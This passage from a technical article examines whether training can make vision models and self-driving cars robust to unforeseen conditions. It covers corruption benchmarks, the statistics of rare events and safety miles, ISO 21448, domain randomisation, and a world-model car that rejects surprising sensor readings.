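Robustness also transferred between types of noise, which it had not done in the 2018 experiments. Training on speckle noise, which is stronger in brighter areas, raised accuracy on impulse noise from 24% to 49%. Rusak and colleagues point out that Geirhos and colleagues had used far stronger noise. The 2018 networks were also trained on distorted images from the start, whereas Rusak and colleagues adapted a network that could already classify clean images, and got worse results when they trained from scratch. The experiments do not separate the effects of these two differences, but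 the complete failure to transfer robustness in 2018 was evidently not a general property of neural networks.

The strength of the noise mattered a great deal, and Rusak and colleagues found the best setting by comparing scores on ImageNet-C itself. A developer preparing for unforeseen corruption has no such scores, so the result shows that a good setting exists but not how to choose one in advance.

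Some robust training can make a classifier much less accurate on other kinds of noise. Adversarial training, for example, uses tiny alterations calculated for each image to cause a wrong answer. A ResNet-50 trained this way scored 29.1% on ImageNet-C, ten points below the ordinary version. Its accuracy in fog was 5.8%, compared with 45.8% for the ordinary network.

Rusak and colleagues had more success with a different worst-case method, in which a second network learns to generate the most harmful noise. The version that produced small patches of noise reached 50.4% on ImageNet-C, slightly above training with plain Gaussian noise. On the corruptions other than noise, it scored 47.0%, about the same as Gaussian training.

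### Similarity between training and test corruptions

These results do not explain why one form of training helps with a given corruption and another does not. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found that this depends largely on how similar the training images and the corrupted images look to a network. In one experiment, networks trained on shifted and overlaid copies of an image, which look much like a blur, became better at classifying images with motion blur, even though they had never seen motion blur in training. Training on colour changes did not improve their performance on these images.

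To measure similarity, they passed images through a trained network before and after a transformation and recorded the average change, f, in the activity of its last hidden layer. Let a be one transformation from the training set A, and let c be a random example of the test corruption, with E its average. The distance is then:

d = min over a in A of ‖f(a) − E[f(c)]‖

The formula uses the closest training transformation rather than the average one because a network can learn from rare examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mix of impulse noise and motion blur, accuracy on impulse noise stayed high until almost none of the mix was impulse noise.

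"On Interaction between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness" (Mintun et al., 2021) tests whether image classifiers make fewer errors on a corruption when the transformations used in training produce similar images. It measures similarity as a distance in a neural network's feature space, and compares the distances with the errors of networks trained on 512 combinations of nine basic transformations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in the CIFAR-10-C test set, a shorter distance went with fewer errors, with a rank correlation above 0.6. The measure worked poorly for brightness.

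This may also explain why two similar experiments had opposite results. Yin and colleagues trained networks on every available corruption except one, and when they left out impulse noise, accuracy on it was 90.2%. Geirhos and colleagues got 11% to 14% on the noise they left out. Yin's training set still included shot noise and speckle noise, whereas Geirhos's included only one other kind of pixel noise. The number of conditions in training may matter less than whether the network processes one of them similarly to the test noise. Human perception is a poor guide to this similarity, since uniform and salt-and-pepper noise looked alike to people.

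Mintun and colleagues then built a new benchmark from ten corruptions that were far from those in ImageNet-C by a related measure. They adjusted the strengths so that a network with standard training would have about the same error rate on both benchmarks. The table shows the error rates of several training methods. ANT is the worst-case noise method from Rusak and colleagues, and Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of an image. AugMix and DeepAugment apply broader mixtures of changes.

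| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on dissimilar corruptions | Improvement over standard training, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1, then 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8, then 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9, then 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3, then 3.8 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1, then 9.4 |

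Every method kept only part of its advantage on the new corruptions. Patch Gaussian and AugMix had almost the same average error on ImageNet-C, so a developer could not have used those averages to choose between them. On the new corruptions, AugMix kept more than half of its improvement and Patch Gaussian kept only an eighth.

The results also varied widely between individual corruptions. ANT cut the error on one new kind of noise from 68.6% to 35.8%, but raised it from 49.4% to 56.9% on images partly covered by a checkerboard. Mintun and colleagues also tested five networks whose robustness came mainly from other sources, such as more training data or a different architecture. Those networks did not get consistently worse on the new benchmark, so the new corruptions were not simply harder than the old ones.

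### Large pretrained models

The early experiments used networks trained on about a million photographs or fewer. Many current vision models learn from hundreds of millions of web images, including blurred, noisy and heavily compressed ones. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C therefore no longer tests such models on unfamiliar input. They searched one of these web collections and easily found images that resembled the benchmark's corruptions. A high score is still useful to someone who expects ordinary blur, but it provides little evidence of how a model will handle corruption that wasn't in its training data.

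Li, Klein and colleagues designed six artificial distortions that are rare even on the web. The table gives the results for a large model pretrained on web images, averaged over five distortion strengths. As in the 2018 study, the model sorted images into 16 categories.

| Distortion | Before training on the distortions | After training on all six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark squares | 88.2% | 97.8% |
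| Shifted strips and colours, as in a faulty video | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Overlaid geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Picture redrawn as bent vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Mosaic of small pictures | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Pasted patches from other images | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The model did well above chance on all six before training on any of them, unlike the 2018 networks on unfamiliar noise. The comparison with people has also changed. Li, Klein and colleagues tested 58 vision models and 19 people, and the best models matched or beat the best people on most of the distortions. People still did better on the strongest version of the vertical lines. The newest models in the study date from 2024, so current ones may score higher.

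Part of the 2018 finding still holds, however. Accuracy fell from 99.8% to as low as 24.6% when the distortion was new to the model, and training on the distortions recovered much of the loss. The distorted images therefore still contained information that the model had not learned to use. The model was trained on all six distortions together, so this experiment doesn't show whether learning one would have helped with the others.

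Common corruptions also still have some effect. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined six models from the CLIP and DINOv2 families, which turn an image into a list of numbers that other programs use. Nine ordinary changes to the images, including compression, brightness and blur, often altered those numbers substantially. Glass blur reduced the accuracy of an ImageNet classifier built on one of the models by 9.4%. Additional training made the models more stable without making them less useful. According to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), data augmentation is still one of the main approaches to corrupted images. The paper also found that features that withstand Gaussian noise and fog become scarcer in the deeper layers of a network.

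### How much training can cover

For image classifiers, the strong version of the coverage claim is false as a general rule. Training on Gaussian noise improved performance on blur and compression, and training on broad mixtures of transformations helped even with corruptions chosen to be unlike them. The weak version still holds, and in practice developers can't easily tell in advance which unlisted conditions their training will cover, or on which it will make performance worse.

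The similarity measure from Mintun and colleagues reduces that uncertainty only for corruptions that developers can already produce, because calculating it requires examples. It can also be wrong. By this measure, the new kind of noise on which ANT did so well was far from the ImageNet-C corruptions, although it closely resembles one of them, impulse noise.

Mintun and colleagues recommend splitting corruptions as developers split other data, using some for training and a separate, dissimilar group for the final test. A car maker could train on noise, blur and rain, for example, and save glare for the final test. A good result would show that the training generalized to at least one condition it didn't include, and a bad one would reveal a weakness before the car was on the road. Once the engineers retrain the car to handle glare, they need a new unseen condition to test how well the training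 generalizes.

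## Why a list of driving conditions cannot be completed

Engineers must list every condition a self-driving car may encounter before they can test it in all of them. They can describe a scene by factors such as rain, sun height, road surface and traffic density, and divide each factor into levels. Twelve factors with 5 levels each produce 5¹², or 244,140,625, different scenes. At one minute per scene, a single computer would take about 464 years to simulate them all.

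That count leaves out timing. If a pedestrian can step into the road during any of 20 different seconds, the total rises to about 4.9 billion. Each additional factor with five levels multiplies the total by five.

Despite this growth, engineers don't need to test every scene to find a failure that depends on only two factors, such as low sun and a wet road. A mathematical design called an orthogonal array covers every pair of levels in 125 scenes, and a larger one covers every group of three in 625. Pairs are worth testing because combined changes can cause failures, as they did in the robot policies.

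But no such design covers a thirteenth factor that nobody listed. If the simulator never produces smoke, running all 244 million scenes will not show how the car behaves in smoke.

### Estimating how much is still unseen

Engineers can estimate how often a car will meet something new without knowing what it will be. The method is the Good-Turing rule, which Alan Turing devised during wartime codebreaking and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Let N be the number of observations so far and N₁ the number of kinds of event that appear among them exactly once. Then:

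P(the next observation is of a new kind) ≈ N₁ / N

Suppose a fleet has made a million observations and 400 kinds of event appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is 400 in 1,000,000, or one in 2,500. This is because an observation picked at random from the record has a 400 in a million chance of being of a kind that is missing from the other 999,999, and the next observation on the road is in almost the same position. If each observation covers one mile, then over another million miles the fleet will have roughly 400 encounters with kinds of event that are not in the current record.

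The rule works only if the observations are independent samples from conditions that stay the same, and miles of driving do not quite meet either requirement. A fleet that meets one flooded street often meets several more that day, so floods no longer count as a condition seen only once, even if they happen once in ten years. Data recorded in summer also gives a poor estimate of how much will be new in winter.

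N₁ also depends on how engineers define a "kind". It will be small if they file every obstacle under "object in the road" and larger if they separate sofas from mattresses. The count leaves out events that the car's software misidentifies, such as a fallen cable recorded as a shadow. The estimate covers all new events, including harmless ones such as a house in an unusual colour.

### Rare events with a heavy tail

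More driving reduces the share of road events that belong to kinds not yet seen, but how quickly depends on how the rare events are distributed. If a few hundred fairly common kinds made up everything that happens on the road, a million observations would include nearly all of them. The unseen share falls more slowly when the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that a great many kinds are each very rare but together make up a substantial share of events.

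Suppose the frequency of the k-th most common driving condition is proportional to 1/k². The share of observations that involve a new condition then falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations. If a fleet meets a new condition once every 2,500 miles after its first million miles, it would need to reach 100 million miles to reduce that rate to once every 25,000 miles, and 10 billion to reduce it to once every 250,000.

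Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, applied this idea to the development of self-driving cars in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018). One way to improve such a car is to drive it until something goes wrong, fix the problem and drive on. Koopman argued that a heavy tail of surprises could prevent this process from ever making the car acceptably safe.

Suppose a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles. If ten equally common kinds of event cause all the surprises, 100 million miles of driving will produce about ten examples of each, and engineers can fix them all. If 100,000 equally common kinds cause them, the same driving will produce about 100 surprises, nearly all different, and fixing every one will remove only about 0.1% of the danger.

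The argument depends on dangerous events on real roads following such a distribution, which it does not establish. The arithmetic also treats each fix as working for only one kind of event. If training a car to avoid a mattress in the road also teaches it to avoid a sofa, far fewer fixes are needed. Koopman recommended generalising from observed surprises to classes of unusual situation, but thought that a car would also need a way to detect when it had met a surprise.

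### Testing without a list

Developers can do without the list by driving the car on real roads and measuring the harm it causes. Real traffic contains unlisted conditions at their natural frequency, so the measurement includes harm from failures that nobody predicted.

The drawback is the distance. Let p be the probability of a death in any one mile and n the number of miles. If the miles are independent, the probability of driving them all without a death is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−pn) when p is small. To rule out a death rate of p with 95% confidence, developers need a distance that a car with that rate would complete without a death only 5% of the time:

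e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and n ≈ 3/p

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to American roads in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of human driving in the United States. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse would take about 275 million miles of driving without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

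That figure is a minimum. By the same method, a single death during the test raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Developers who want to show that the car is better than human drivers, or to measure its death rate with any precision, need many more miles. The table gives the distances that Kalra and Paddock calculated at 95% confidence. The distance in the last row also gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

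| Aim of the test | Deaths (human rate 1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no worse than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

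Driverless Future, a website about self-driving vehicles, objected that such calculations should count fatal crashes instead of deaths. Counting crashes gives 291 million miles for the first test. Crashes fit the assumption of independence better, because one crash can kill several people, but the choice makes little difference to the result.

### The miles that driverless fleets have covered

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles. Their successor, Waymo, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (观点新媒体, 2026) cites the head of Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, as saying the total had passed 300 million by late October. Waymo alone has therefore driven further than the 275 million miles in the simplest test.

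Passing that distance is not enough, because the test also requires that nobody died. Waymo does not report deaths separately and states that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on them. It combines deaths with serious injuries, and its figures imply about 3 such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. For crashes with any reported injury, the rate was 0.67 per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers. The evidence on injuries is strong because the difference is far too large to be chance and, although the analysis is Waymo's own, it uses crash reports that the US road safety regulator requires.

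Tesla has much less driverless experience. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that the company's robotaxis had driven 380,000 miles without a safety monitor in the car by late July 2026 and more than a million by early September. On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles, but *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) notes that the company did not make clear whether this includes supervised driving. Even if all 10 million miles were unsupervised and nobody died, the rule of three would exclude only death rates above about 30 per 100 million miles, more than 27 times the average for human drivers.

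Large fleets make driving long distances less impractical than it seemed in 2016, but they do not answer the question that Kalra and Paddock asked. In a mailing-list discussion of their report, Lorenzo Strigini, a specialist in software reliability, distinguishes deciding whether to allow mass operation from judging whether a fleet already operating at scale has proved safe enough (Strigini, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). Waymo gathered most of its evidence while carrying passengers on public roads, which exposed other people to whatever risk the cars posed.

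### New software and new routes

The rule of three assumes that all n miles are trials of the same car under the same conditions. Strigini credits Koopman with observing that this assumption is normally wrong. Developers update the software, and the fleet moves into new areas.

Suppose a fleet has driven 300 million miles without a death, spread evenly over 30 versions of its software. The latest version has driven only 10 million of those miles, from which engineers could rule out only rates above 30 deaths per 100 million miles. They can count the earlier miles only if they have other reasons to believe no update made the car more dangerous. Waymo pools the data from its releases because splitting it would reduce statistical power, and it judges each new release by a separate set of tests before using it on the road.

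A change of route raises a similar problem. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets, not motorways, in cities with little or no snow. However many miles it includes, it provides very little evidence about driving on ice. A condition that occurs once in a million miles in Phoenix may occur every winter morning in a northern city.

Strigini therefore recommends asking how much a period of safe driving adds to the confidence that engineers had beforehand. The answer depends on their starting point, as a simplified case shows. Suppose a new version of the software is either good, with 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, or bad, with 5. After 10 million miles without a death, engineers should be only slightly more confident that it is good. Those who were 90% sure should be 93% sure, and those who were 50% sure should be 61% sure. After 100 million miles without a death, both groups should be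 about 99% sure or more.

Engineers have to base their confidence beforehand on design reviews, simulation and tests on chosen scenarios. Most of these methods need a list of conditions, so they can miss any condition that isn't on it.

### How ISO 21448 treats unknown hazards

ISO 21448 is an international safety standard for road vehicles. It deals with harm from a system that works as designed but whose design is inadequate for the situation. For example, a camera with no faults might be designed in a way that means it cannot detect a pedestrian against low sun.

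The standard divides scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. When developers discover an unknown hazardous scenario through analysis or testing, they reclassify it as known and can then improve the design or exclude the scenario from the operating domain. They must argue that the remaining risk is low enough to meet criteria they have set, but they don't have to prove that no unknown hazards are left.

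Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, point out that the standard is abstract and discusses only vaguely what those criteria could be for a particular machine learning method, or how to uncover hazards that nobody has thought of. It also emphasises that developers should keep gathering safety evidence after release, since evidence from the design stage can only be partial.

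Haider and colleagues add that engineers cannot specify unknown events, because an event they can specify is no longer unknown. They recommend that engineers instead work out how unknown events could show up in a given task. For example, engineers cannot name everything that might fall off a lorry, but they can expect obstacles of unfamiliar shape to appear suddenly in the lane ahead. This is a sensible way to design tests, but it still depends on what engineers can imagine.

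### From an incomplete list to inadequate training

Advocates of runtime detection often argue that training cannot be enough because no list of conditions is complete. That conclusion follows only if a trained system fails in conditions outside the list, and if those failures are frequent and harmful enough to matter.

An incomplete list of driving conditions does not show that the missing conditions will cause failures, or that such failures will be frequent. Training with noise sometimes helped image classifiers handle corruptions absent from their training data, so a condition can be missing from training and still cause no trouble. A car could also have thousands of unlisted weaknesses and still be safer than a human driver if each one causes a failure only once in many billions of miles.

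Supporters of training can go further and argue that training doesn't need a list. Nobody can list every pair of whole numbers, but a short rule is enough to add any two of them. Similarly, a driver who always drives slowly enough to stop within the distance she can see is clear will stop for a sofa, a cow or a fallen tree, even if she has never practised with one.

Broad randomisation of a simulator similarly keeps the policy from relying on any one feature. Waymo's record gives this reply some support. The company argues that its cars must be able to handle many of the difficult situations that people meet, because their crash rates are so far below those of human drivers.

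The reply refutes the claim that training can never be enough. A policy might well have learned rules general enough for every condition it will ever meet, but it is much harder to find out whether it has. For instance, the rule about stopping distance works only while the car can tell which part of the road is clear, and engineers have to test that ability in fog, glare, spray and any other conditions they think of. People also have to choose what to vary when they use randomisation.

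### Choosing what to randomise

Developers usually guess how widely to randomise a simulator and then test the policy on the real machine, which is risky if they guessed wrong. In *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025) tried to make that choice less arbitrary with a method that estimates, before that test, whether the range is wide enough.

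One method trains a policy together with several critics, which are networks that predict how much reward an action will eventually bring. Developers train the critics to predict accurately in familiar simulations and to give different predictions in altered ones. They then give the critics a small set of recordings from the place where the robot will work. If the critics' predictions differ by more than a threshold, the developers widen the range of one simulated property, retrain and check again.

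In simulation, Danesh and colleagues varied sensor or starting noise, friction and the robot's mass. In one test, they multiplied a four-legged robot's mass by 5 and then by 10. As the training range approached the target conditions, the critics' estimates for the target recordings differed less and the policy earned more reward under those conditions.

They also tested the method on ANYmal-D, a real four-legged robot, using ten recordings of it walking under an existing safe policy. When training varied the robot's body mass by up to 1 kg either way, the critics' disagreement exceeded the threshold, so the researchers did not run the policy on the robot. After further training with variations of up to 3 kg, the policy passed. The researchers widened the range of ground friction in the same way. The robot then completed every 60-second trial on concrete, carpet and polished stone flooring,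 and carried a 3 kg load without failing.

This is good evidence that the method can choose a suitable range for a given property. It identified 1 kg as too little and 3 kg as enough, so the simulator's default of 5 kg was unnecessary. But people had chosen mass and friction as the properties to vary, and the final trials tested the robot with an added load and on different floors, so they provide no evidence of how it would walk with a loose joint or a delayed sensor signal.

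The method can reveal some bad choices. If the critics still disagree however far the developers widen the range, Danesh and colleagues advise stopping to reconsider what the simulation varies or whether the recordings are suitable. This warning is reliable only if the recordings represent the target conditions, as they acknowledge. Ten independent recordings would miss a condition present in a quarter of all runs about 6% of the time, and one present in 1% of runs about 90% of the time. If a condition is missing, the critics could agree on all ten recordings even if the policy would fall over the first time it occurred.

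## A simulated car that discards surprising sensor readings

Even careful developers may leave out of training a condition that a car later meets. Zollicoffer and colleagues built a simulated car designed to handle such conditions while it drives. Its world model predicts the situation at every step, and the car ignores sensor readings that differ too much from the prediction. Their experiments test both parts of the detection claim, the alarm and the response to it.

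### How the world model measures surprise

Most of the experiments use DreamerV3, which learns a world model and then trains its policy on sequences that the model generates. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, reported that it learned more than 150 tasks, from simulated robots to Minecraft, with a single group of settings. In use, it repeats four operations at every step t:

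1. It updates its memory, h, from the previous memory, state and action: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).
2. It predicts the current state, z, from the memory alone: p(zₜ | hₜ).
3. It infers the current state from the memory and the new sensor reading, x: q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ).
4. Its policy chooses an action from the memory and the inferred state.

Surprise is the difference between the predicted state and the inferred one. Zollicoffer and colleagues measure it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, summed over all possible states:

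KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(z) × ln(q(z) / p(z))

The result is zero if the reading leaves the prediction unchanged. It grows as the reading moves probability towards states that the model had treated as unlikely. The unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits.

Suppose a much simpler model has only two states, "lane clear" and "lane blocked", and predicts them with probabilities (0.9, 0.1). A clean camera image changes these to (0.85, 0.15), so the surprise is small:

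0.85 × ln(0.85/0.9) + 0.15 × ln(0.15/0.1) ≈ 0.012 nats

A corrupted image changes them to (0.2, 0.8), which is about 110 times as surprising:

0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) ≈ 1.36 nats

DreamerV3's training reduces surprise on familiar input, but Hafner and colleagues designed it to stop doing so once the divergence is below 1 nat. A trained model's ordinary surprise may therefore be well above zero, so a detector has to compare each value with the normal level. In the driving experiments, average surprise rose as the noise became stronger, but some noisy images may still have scored lower than some clean ones.

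The measure comes from psychology. Itti and Baldi (2005), in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, defined surprise as how much new data changes an observer's beliefs, rather than how unpredictable the data are. Zarcone, van Schijndel and colleagues (2016), in *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing*, illustrate the difference with static on a television. Nobody can predict the pixels in any frame of static, but only the first frames are surprising, because the viewer soon concludes that something is wrong with the set and further static does not change that belief.

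Leaves moving in the wind need not cause an alarm, since their exact positions hardly affect the car's estimate of the road. But a lasting fault could also stop being surprising if the car keeps accepting the faulty readings and its memory adapts to them.

### How one bad image affects later steps

A corrupted image distorts the inferred state, and the policy acts on that state immediately. The next memory update also uses the distorted state, so the error outlasts the image that caused it. Errors also compound when a wrong action leads to an unfamiliar view.

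In the two-state model, suppose the lane has a 90% chance of staying as it is from one step to the next. If the car accepts the corrupted reading of (0.2, 0.8), its next prediction for "lane clear" is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.26. A clean image that returns the state to (0.85, 0.15) then has a surprise of about 0.77 nats. If the car had discarded the corrupted reading and kept its own prediction, the same image would have a surprise of only 0.003 nats.

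Accepting one bad reading can therefore make later good readings look suspicious, so Zollicoffer and colleagues reject a corrupted reading before it enters the memory.

### Choosing among several sensors

Engineers often protect machines against broken sensors by installing several that measure the same thing and shutting off any that disagree with the rest. Zollicoffer and colleagues assume that unfamiliar noise would affect all the duplicates alike, so they use sources that provide different information. In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, the car has seven sources: a forward camera, a laser scanner that measures distance (lidar), a collision sensor and four top-down maps that show different details.

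The car looks for the combination of sources whose readings produce the least surprise, and acts on the state inferred from that combination. Seven sources have 127 possible combinations, not counting the empty one, so checking them all at every step would be slow. The faster method that Zollicoffer and colleagues use has three stages:

1. Measure the surprise from each source alone, with the others blanked out.
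2. Rank the sources from most to least surprising.
3. Blank out the most surprising source, then the second as well, and so on, measuring the surprise each time. Use whichever reading or combination had the lowest surprise.

This takes at most 14 measurements for seven sources. In the CARLA tests it usually scored about as well as checking every combination.

Under the selection rule, a source that contains nothing relevant can look like the most reliable one, because the formula gives zero surprise when a reading does not change the prediction. Developers can reduce this risk by listing sources that the car must always use, an option that Zollicoffer and colleagues mention.

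### Training the car to work without some sensors

Blanking out a source is itself a distribution shift. A world model that always had seven sources in training will produce high surprise when one disappears, whether or not the others are working. Zollicoffer and colleagues therefore train the model with sensor dropout, which blanks out a random selection of sources at each training step. With seven sources, they draw the number to blank out at random from zero to six, so the model loses three on average and always keeps at least one.

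Training started more slowly with dropout, but final scores on six tasks were similar or slightly higher and varied less. An earlier study, *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation* (2017), found that policies trained without dropout performed poorly when some sensors failed. In that study, dropout slightly lowered the final score under normal conditions.

Experiments with robot arms show that a faulty sensor can be worse than none, which is why both parts of the method matter. *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?* (2026) tested policies trained on complete depth images, which record the distance to each point, by giving them images with missing readings. When readings were missing at the camera's rate, one policy's success rate was 27.1 percentage points lower than that of a similar policy that had never used depth. A second policy's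 was 14.2 points lower, and a third showed no clear difference.

But shutting off a bad sensor helps only if the policy has learned to work without it. These policies had learned to rely on depth, so they did at least 10 points worse with blank depth images than with the incomplete ones.

### Driving on predictions when the only camera fails

A car with one camera has no other source to use. In this version, Zollicoffer and colleagues check each image as follows:

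1. The model redraws the image with its memory blanked out, and the car calculates the average difference between the original pixels and the redrawn ones.
2. If the difference is below a threshold, the car uses the image.
3. If not, the model redraws the image using its memory, which may remove light noise, and the car checks the cleaned version. If it passes, the car uses it.
4. If the cleaned version also fails, the car discards it and acts on the state that the world model predicts. It continues in this way until an image passes, and then realigns its memory with what the camera shows.

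The main single-camera experiments therefore use the error in redrawing an image, instead of KL divergence, as the alarm score. The threshold is five standard deviations above the average error in normal driving. If those errors followed a bell curve, about one normal image in 3.5 million would exceed the threshold, or one every 32 hours at 30 images a second. But real errors may not follow a bell curve, and without any assumption about their distribution, the only guarantee is that at most one normal image in 26 exceeds the threshold. That could mean more than one false alarm a second.

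Predictions also get worse the longer the car relies on them. In the two-state model, the predicted probability that the lane is clear falls from 90% to 82% after one discarded reading and to about 54% after ten. DreamerV3 can predict much further ahead than this toy model. Hafner and colleagues show it generating 45 frames of video from five real frames and the actions taken. But no prediction can include a pedestrian who steps out after the camera fails, and a car driving on predictions for two seconds at 50 km/h covers about 28 metres.

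### Results in simulated driving

Zollicoffer and colleagues tested the multi-sensor version on three CARLA tasks: stopping at a stop sign, turning right and driving on a four-lane road. They corrupted up to five sources with static, glare, delayed images or jitter, which here means random changes in brightness and contrast. Each result covers 15,000 steps of driving, during which the car's actions affected what it observed next. They compared the method with three others:

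- an ordinary DreamerV3 agent
- an agent trained on data with added Gaussian noise
- an agent trained with missing sensors but with no way to decide which ones to ignore

The ordinary agent's score fell fastest as more sources failed, often to around zero or below. The agent that selected its sources lost much less and usually scored highest. Its advantage was clearest under glare and jitter. Delayed images reduced every agent's score. A delayed image is a real view of the road from a moment earlier, so it may differ too little from the prediction to look surprising.

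In the stop-sign task with Gaussian noise, however, the selecting agent did about as well as the agent trained on that noise. Ordinary robust training may therefore be enough when developers know which noise to expect. Runtime selection helped more with noise the other agent had not trained on, as one would expect from the argument for detection.

This was a weak test of robust training, though, because the competing agent had trained on only one kind of noise. Image classifiers trained on broad mixtures of corruptions tolerate many outside the mixture, so an agent trained on static, blur, blocked patches and brightness changes might have closed much of the gap.

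It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from detection. The selecting agent had trained with sensor dropout, which increases tolerance of missing data even without detection. The third competitor had also trained with missing sensors and did worse, so selection probably helped, but that agent used a different method, taken from earlier research. A cleaner test would give two identically trained agents the same faults and let only one choose its sources.

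The tests also always left at least one source clean, whereas heavy snow or a power fault could affect every sensor on a real car at once. The four top-down maps make the simulated problem easier too, because CARLA draws them from its own record of the scene. A real car would have to build such maps partly from its cameras, so glare in a camera would damage the maps as well.

Safety Gymnasium, the other simulator, records harm separately from task performance. An agent moves to a goal or presses buttons while avoiding obstacles, and unsafe collisions add to its cost. With noise in its camera views, the selecting agent had the most robust scores, and its ratio of score to cost was competitive with the other agents'.

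That ratio is an imperfect measure of safety. An agent with a score of 10 and a cost of 5 has a ratio of 2, while one with a score of 24 and a cost of 8 causes more harm but has a ratio of 3. The tests are also too short to rule out rare accidents. Even 15,000 independent steps without a dangerous act would, by the rule of three, exclude only rates above one in 5,000 steps.

With a single camera, the rejection method scored highest on the four-lane task under every type of noise. It beat the ordinary agent, a standard image filter and a world model from *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024), which is trained to ignore irrelevant detail. For all the methods, increasing the share of corrupted images hurt performance more than making the corruption stronger.

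### A detector trained on one kind of noise

Zollicoffer and colleagues tried two other alarm scores for the single camera: KL surprise and a score from a classifier they trained on 200,000 images to recognise Gaussian noise. The table gives the average driving scores on the four-lane task.

| Noise | Classifier, 75% of images corrupted | Surprise, 75% corrupted | Classifier, 87.5% corrupted | Surprise, 87.5% corrupted |
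|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 571.9 | 241.7 | 391.2 | 164.1 |
| Blocked patches | 483.5 | 275.6 | 228.6 | 257.5 |
| Colour fringes | −188.4 | 105.5 | −439.1 | −18.1 |
| Jitter | −466.1 | 71.7 | −1,237.0 | 39.2 |
| Glare | −578.1 | 100.4 | −717.2 | 55.1 |

The classifier did much better on the noise it had been trained on, and it also did well on blocked patches at the lower level. It did far worse than surprise on the other three types. A detector trained on examples of noise can therefore have the same coverage problem as a policy trained on them.

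The surprise method avoided the worst results without examples of noise, but its scores were modest and varied widely between runs. For glare with 75% of images corrupted, the average was 100.4 and the standard deviation was 130.7. A developer who expects mainly static would do better with the classifier, but would risk a very bad result in glare.

### Better video from a corrupted recording

Zollicoffer and colleagues also tested rejection on a different kind of world model, Nvidia's video-generation model Cosmos Predict 2.5. They corrupted 75% of a recording of a robot arm pouring liquid into a glass and had the model continue it. Rejecting corrupted frames raised the average quality score from 0.755 to 0.810. The improvement was largest for jitter, from 0.719 to 0.812, and smallest for blocked patches, from 0.787 to 0.810.

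The score combines eight measures, such as sharpness, smooth motion and whether the objects keep their appearance. None of them measures safety, and the model did not control a robot. A sharp, smooth video of the arm pouring liquid onto the table could score well. The result suggests the idea is not limited to DreamerV3, although it comes from a single scene.

### A faulty camera or a child in the road

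In the two-state example, a corrupted image changed the state from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.8). A clean image of a child who has just run into the road could make the same change. The surprise would be 1.36 nats in both cases, but the car should ignore the first image and brake for the second.

Having several sensors can make this worse. Suppose the camera and the lidar both detect the child, each with a surprise of 1.36 nats. A map that shows only the planned route has no pedestrians on it, so it leaves the prediction unchanged and has a surprise of zero. A majority vote would favor the camera and the lidar, but the least-surprise rule would select the map, and the car would drive on. One of the seven sources in the CARLA experiments is a map of this kind.

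A car would not necessarily make this mistake. If its world model had been trained on many examples of pedestrians stepping out, it would assign the event a higher probability, and the reading would be less surprising. A list of required sources that included the camera would also help.

The single-camera check is less likely to make the car ignore the child, because it tests whether the model can redraw the image without using its memory. A model that has seen children before can redraw one who appears suddenly, and a distant child fills too few pixels to raise the average error much. The check is more likely to reject an image of something large and unfamiliar, such as an overturned lorry across the road.

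This method makes the car disregard surprising readings, whereas a driver who sees something unexpected usually looks at it more closely. Itti and Baldi found that surprise was the best predictor of where people look in a video.

### What Zollicoffer and colleagues offer in reply

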